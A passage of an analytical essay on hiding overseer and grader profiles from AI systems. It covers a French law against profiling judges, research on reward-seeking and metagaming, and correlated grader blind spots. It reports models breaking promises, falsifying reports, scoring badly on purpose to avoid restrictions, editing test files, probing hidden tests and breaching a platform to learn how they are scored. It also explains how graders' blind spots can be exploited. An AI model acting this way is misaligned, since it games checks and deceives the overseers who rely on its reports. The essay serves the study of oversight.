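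Other entrants came closer to withholding by proposing to compress the predictor's internal state before the reporter receives it, keeping enough to answer many questions but discarding whatever would show what a human will believe. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes for this idea but found a way it might fail. The most efficient way to compress the state might be to simulate a human and keep only what the human would find meaningful, which would copy the human's mistakes. The center wasn't sure that any real system would have enough computing power to do this, and it thought that compression would make dishonest reporting harder.

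Scrambling hides a profile from people who look inside the system, but it can't hide what the system does with the profile. Suppose auditors later find flaws in 100 of the planner's plans. If the usual official missed the flaws in 60 of those plans, and equally careful officials whom the system has never encountered miss them in only 30, the flaws are suspiciously well suited to getting past the usual official. This test can't detect a profile that the system isn't using yet, and it requires the city to have auditors who can find what its officials missed.

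### A law against profiling judges

A government can punish people for using what they know about how officials judge, even if it can't keep them from learning it. France has done this for judges. A 2016 law provided for courts to publish their rulings online in bulk, and in 2019 parliament decided to leave judges' names in them by default. Article 33 of Law 2019-222, of March 23, 2019, bars anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their professional practices, "real or supposed." The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

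Terlier, Forteza and other members of parliament introduced the ban in *Amendement n° 1425* (2018) to prevent rankings showing, for example, that one judge is harsher than another or sides more often with women than with men. The law has the same form as the narrower rule. A company may study how courts in general treat unfair dismissals, but may not use a judge's name to predict how that judge will rule on the next one. The loss to legal research may be small. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a developer of legal software recalls that an official report cited the developer's testimony to show that judges' names added nothing to that kind of analysis.

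The words "or effect" would be important in a similar rule for AI, because a ban on deliberately building overseer models would miss a system that formed one by itself while learning to get plans approved. But the French ban applies only to the reuse of identity data, so its wording doesn't clearly cover a profile attached to an anonymous account, which is all the transit planner needs.

Ludet's working group, which heard more than 60 people, found that the ban has had some effect, because legal publishers and legal technology companies refrain from profiling judges. Companies in the United States, which has no such ban, use court data to profile them. The group also found that nobody really monitors compliance in France, that monitoring would be difficult, and that anyone on the internet can profile a judge very easily, including people abroad who want to destabilize the courts. A prosecutor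 could examine the products sold by companies that obey the ban, but a profile inside a neural network would be much harder to notice.

The group concluded almost unanimously that courts should remove judges' names from the rulings they put online, while keeping the ban. Article 10 of a 2026 criminal justice bill would have done this, to stop people from profiling judges with generative AI. In June the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, voted to delete the article. Houlié (2026) argued in *Amendement n° 6* that removing the names would make rulings harder to understand and weaken the rights of the defense. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued in *Amendement n° 26* that well-funded private companies could reconstruct the missing information but citizens and independent researchers could not. On July 9 the Sénat, the upper house, passed a text whose Article 10 covers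 an unrelated subject, and the bill became Law 2026-651 two weeks later.

The same objection applies to hiding an AI system's overseers from everyone. Lawyers told Ludet's group that they need to know who a judge is to challenge one who may be biased, and residents have a similar interest in knowing who approves their metro. The city could publish the official's name and hide it only from the planning system, but it would then have to prevent the system from reading the city's website.

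## When the overseer is an automated grader

Suppose the city replaces the official who reads the planner's drafts with a program that scores them. AI developers call such a program a *grader*. Some graders run fixed tests, for example to check whether code gives the right output. Others are language models that score work against written criteria. Graders now score much of the work in AI training and testing, because a system in training produces far more than people could read.

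The distinction between general and particular knowledge at first seems to carry over easily to automated graders. A system has general knowledge of grading if it knows that graders usually check whatever the instructions mention and often run tests the system can't see. If it also knows that this city's grader never opens the ridership forecast, it has the beginnings of an overseer model.

But a grader's profile can be much easier to get than a person's. A grader is software, so a system that finds its file can read the whole profile at once, which it can't do with a person. A grader can also score a million plans as easily as forty, which gives the system far more verdicts to learn from.

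### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Reward-seeking* means acting on what one believes the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking system and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior follows:

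1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, about a fictional world. In this world, OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing code, and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with nothing in the prompt about who prefers what.
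4. The researchers compare how often each copy writes code in the first way.

One of the choices is between a list comprehension, which builds a list in a single line of Python, and a longer loop. It is purely a matter of style. The measure is

grader gap = rate<sub>f</sub>(G<sub>f</sub>, D<sub>¬f</sub>) − rate<sub>f</sub>(G<sub>¬f</sub>, D<sub>f</sub>),

where *f* is a feature of the code, such as list comprehensions, and ¬*f* is its opposite. The first term is how often *f* appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader, G, prefers *f* and the other party, D, prefers ¬*f*. The second term is the same rate for the copy with the opposite beliefs. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that sided with the other party might have rates of 30% and 80%, for a gap of −50, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

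The researchers needed the other party because beliefs about one authority can spread to another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that list comprehensions were preferred under European Union law. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and began writing list comprehensions. A model that learned only what the grader likes might similarly assume that users like it too, and acting on that assumption to please users would not be reward-seeking.

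The researchers also tried a simpler experiment that stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but some models took the statement for a trap and sided against the grader, apparently because they thought whoever was really scoring them would reward that. Beliefs from training are harder to recognize as part of a test. In a scan of about 80,000 responses, the researchers found only one in which a model openly considered that the implanted information might be false, though a model could have doubts without writing them down.

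The researchers applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run from the development of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model to be capable and included no safety training. At each stage, they made 36 copies of the model, one for each combination of three coding style choices, six pairings of authorities and two directions. The authorities were the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

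On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever authority the grader opposed. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents said. Better memory doesn't seem to explain the result either, because the model could recall the grader's preference almost perfectly at every stage. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks.

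### Keeping a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers ran the same kind of experiment on honesty. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

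| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model can avoid a penalty by falsifying a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. This is the most direct evidence so far that a system's beliefs about a particular overseer can change its behavior, and any supervisor would care about the behavior tested.

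This evidence supports the narrower rule less strongly than it first appears to. The late model broke its promise about as often before training on any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so that belief added very little. The large change came from the opposite belief, which made the model more honest. If the developer had withheld all information about this grader's preferences, the model would presumably have kept breaking most of its promises.

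One of the model's written chains of reasoning suggests why, although Højmark and colleagues chose it as a vivid example. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its work usually passes if the tests pass, made the promise and broke it. The expectation that passing the tests is usually enough is general knowledge of grading, and the model could have learned it from the rest of its training without any document about OpenAI's grader.

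The experiment also doesn't clearly separate knowledge of a particular grader from knowledge of graders in general. The documents describe a grader that OpenAI uses throughout its training, so it is more like a whole department than a single official. If a model has been trained only with one company's graders, its general knowledge of grading may be nearly the same as its knowledge of those graders.

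To check that the gap measures what they think it does, the researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader instead. The researchers attribute this mostly to weak training of that version, since the original model already favored the grader.

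A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded only passing the tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. With gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. With Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat. The documents about graders never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than this one way of cheating.

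The main weakness is that the rise over training comes from a single run of one model, which was never publicly released in this form. The tasks were also short, and the researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the beliefs reliably affected behavior.

### Guessing at a grader nobody mentioned

The researchers gave the copies in that experiment definite beliefs, but a system usually has to guess. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied such guesses in the same o3 training run. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about how the work will be scored or monitored when that is not part of the task. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code is metagaming, whether or not such tests exist.

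In tests of whether the model would behave well, the share of responses in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run, which contained no tests of that kind. The share stayed at zero in tests of engineering ability, though broader metagaming rose there too. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

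The model's idea of its overseers was often vague. It came to use words such as "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work. Across five tests that Apollo and OpenAI had used, it mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI." The evaluation organization METR had similarly found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized a test but attributed it to the wrong organization. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are not sure the mentions of Redwood were mistakes, because their model seemed to use the name for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing.

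A system can be influenced by the thought of an overseer without correctly identifying one. Earlier work by the same group had found that o3's remarks about being in a test affected how often it misbehaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a quite specific guess about an overseer. A user asked an early version of the model to schedule a lesson to go live on a certain date, but the computer's clock showed a later date. Although nobody had told the model that there was a grader, it speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date and considered how to satisfy a grader in that position, instead of asking the user what to do.

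In another case, the early model was adding a post to a company's social media scheduler. It used the user's instructions to list four things the grader probably checked, such as whether the post included the discount code and left out hashtags. The model had never encountered this grader, but it could build a plausible profile of it from the instructions and general knowledge of grading.

That profile may have done no harm, because a grader that checks exactly what the user asked for gives a reward-seeking model a reason to do it. Problems arise when the grader can't check a requirement. In a test of biological knowledge, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards faced two conflicting goals and favored the one that was easier to verify, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't check the other.

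Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open speculation in the finished Opus 4.8, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models. But a model may think about its overseers without writing about them. In the falsified-report test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses at the end of o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about its overseers or had only stopped writing about them. In a test where the model could avoid restrictions by deliberately scoring badly, however, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

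### Awareness that the text doesn't show

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in its models' activations, the internal numbers that probes read. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of such thoughts in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of one underlying model with different safeguards. The researchers used a tool that translates the model's activations into short plain-language descriptions. They applied it to 50 randomly chosen points in each training episode and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. They distinguished passive awareness, in which the model represents only that something will score its work, from exploitative awareness,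 in which it also represents how its actions will look to the grader.

Most of the awareness was passive, and almost none of it appeared in the model's written reasoning. Exploitative awareness occurred almost entirely in training tasks that Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit. In a separate example, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and used it, and its written reasoning presented the choice as ordinary engineering. The tool's description of the agent's activations at that point referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'".

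The translation tool can invent things, so Anthropic checked its output against simpler probes, and the results broadly matched. Awareness of graders grew over training. When researchers suppressed it, the model's style of communication changed and its reward fell. The effects they found were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no reason to think this awareness was seriously harming the model's behavior. Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of the model from the one it released.

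Passive awareness applies general knowledge, while exploitative awareness requires at least a rough model of a particular grader. The narrower rule would target only the exploitative kind, which seems about right given these results. But to enforce it, a developer would have to keep passive awareness from becoming exploitative, and a system that detects that its work will be scored already has a reason to infer how.

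### Reasons to go looking

A developer can hide a grader by keeping its code, criteria and test cases where the system can't read them. This may stop the system from exploiting the grader, but it can also lead the system to search for the hidden material.

Suppose a grader approves 80% of honest plans, 30% of ordinary flawed plans, and 95% of flawed plans tailored to its blind spots (the numbers are invented). A system that pursues only approval will submit honest plans as long as it doesn't know the blind spots, so withholding that knowledge works. But learning the blind spots would raise its approval rate by 15 points, so it has a reason to find them. If the developer improved the grader until it approved 95% of honest plans, the system would gain nothing by learning the blind spots, unless flawed plans also took less effort.

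Some AI systems try to find out how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 from the capabilities run searched for grading scripts or opened them in up to a third of their attempts at some tests. They also cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored them.

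A system may search even when there is nothing to find. The researchers asked Redwood's cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, in an ordinary chat, which coding style users preferred. They discarded 23 of its 96 answers, which gave no usable preference. In those answers, the model typically tried to look up the preference on the web or in a code repository that didn't exist, although it had no tools for either.

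None of this shows that withholding the criteria causes the searching. These models' training had rewarded high scores, and they might have searched just as much for the exact test cases if they had been given the criteria. A developer could test this by giving one group of agents the full scoring rules and another group none, then counting how often each group tries to reach the grader. If the group with the rules tried much less often, hiding the rules would have a real drawback.

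Telling the system everything about its grader would remove its reason to search for that information, but only because it would already have it. Schools handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam secret. A developer could likewise publish what the grader is supposed to reward and hide the particular tests. Developers who monitor access to those tests would also learn something about a system that tried to open them.

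Filtering documents about the grader out of the training data would help somewhat, but it would not hide the scores.

### Graders that miss the same things

The blind-spot example with 100 kinds of flaw favored the narrower rule only to the extent that overseers miss different flaws, and copies of one grader miss nearly the same ones. If a city runs the same language model ten times on a plan, it gets something much closer to one opinion with some random variation than to the ten partly independent opinions it would get from ten officials.

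Using graders from different companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

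Even partial overlap in graders' blind spots makes a panel much less reliable. In that example, three overseers each independently missed 10% of flaws, so only 0.1% got past all three. If all graders share half of their blind spots, about 5% of flaws will get past all three, and adding seven more graders will hardly change this. General knowledge of how language models err would then be enough to get flaws past the whole panel.

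The problem is worse if the system and its grader are the same model or closely related models. The system can then grade its own draft, and a flaw it misses will probably get past the grader too. A developer can't withhold a profile of the grader if the system can work one out from its own judgments. Even an honest system will leave in mistakes that neither it nor the grader can detect. Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own.

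Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 for a related bias by telling it that Claude had written the transcripts it was grading, and found no measurable increase in leniency. A different, smaller model had written all the transcripts so that Opus 4.8 would not be grading its own work. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.8 doesn't favor work attributed to Claude, but it doesn't show whether the model would notice its own characteristic errors.

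It is uncertain whether graders share blind spots more than people do. The studies of correlated errors mostly used questions with fixed answers, which is a different task from finding the flaw in a long plan. People also make many of the same mistakes. A developer could find out by running the planted-flaw test on ten people and ten graders.

The developer has some advantages with graders that it lacks with people. It can run a grader on 100,000 planted flaws overnight, list the kinds the grader misses, and write a separate check for each. It can also combine overseers that work in very different ways. A simulation that runs a million passengers through the proposed network is unaffected by a confident summary, though it may miss a misleading paragraph that a language model would catch.
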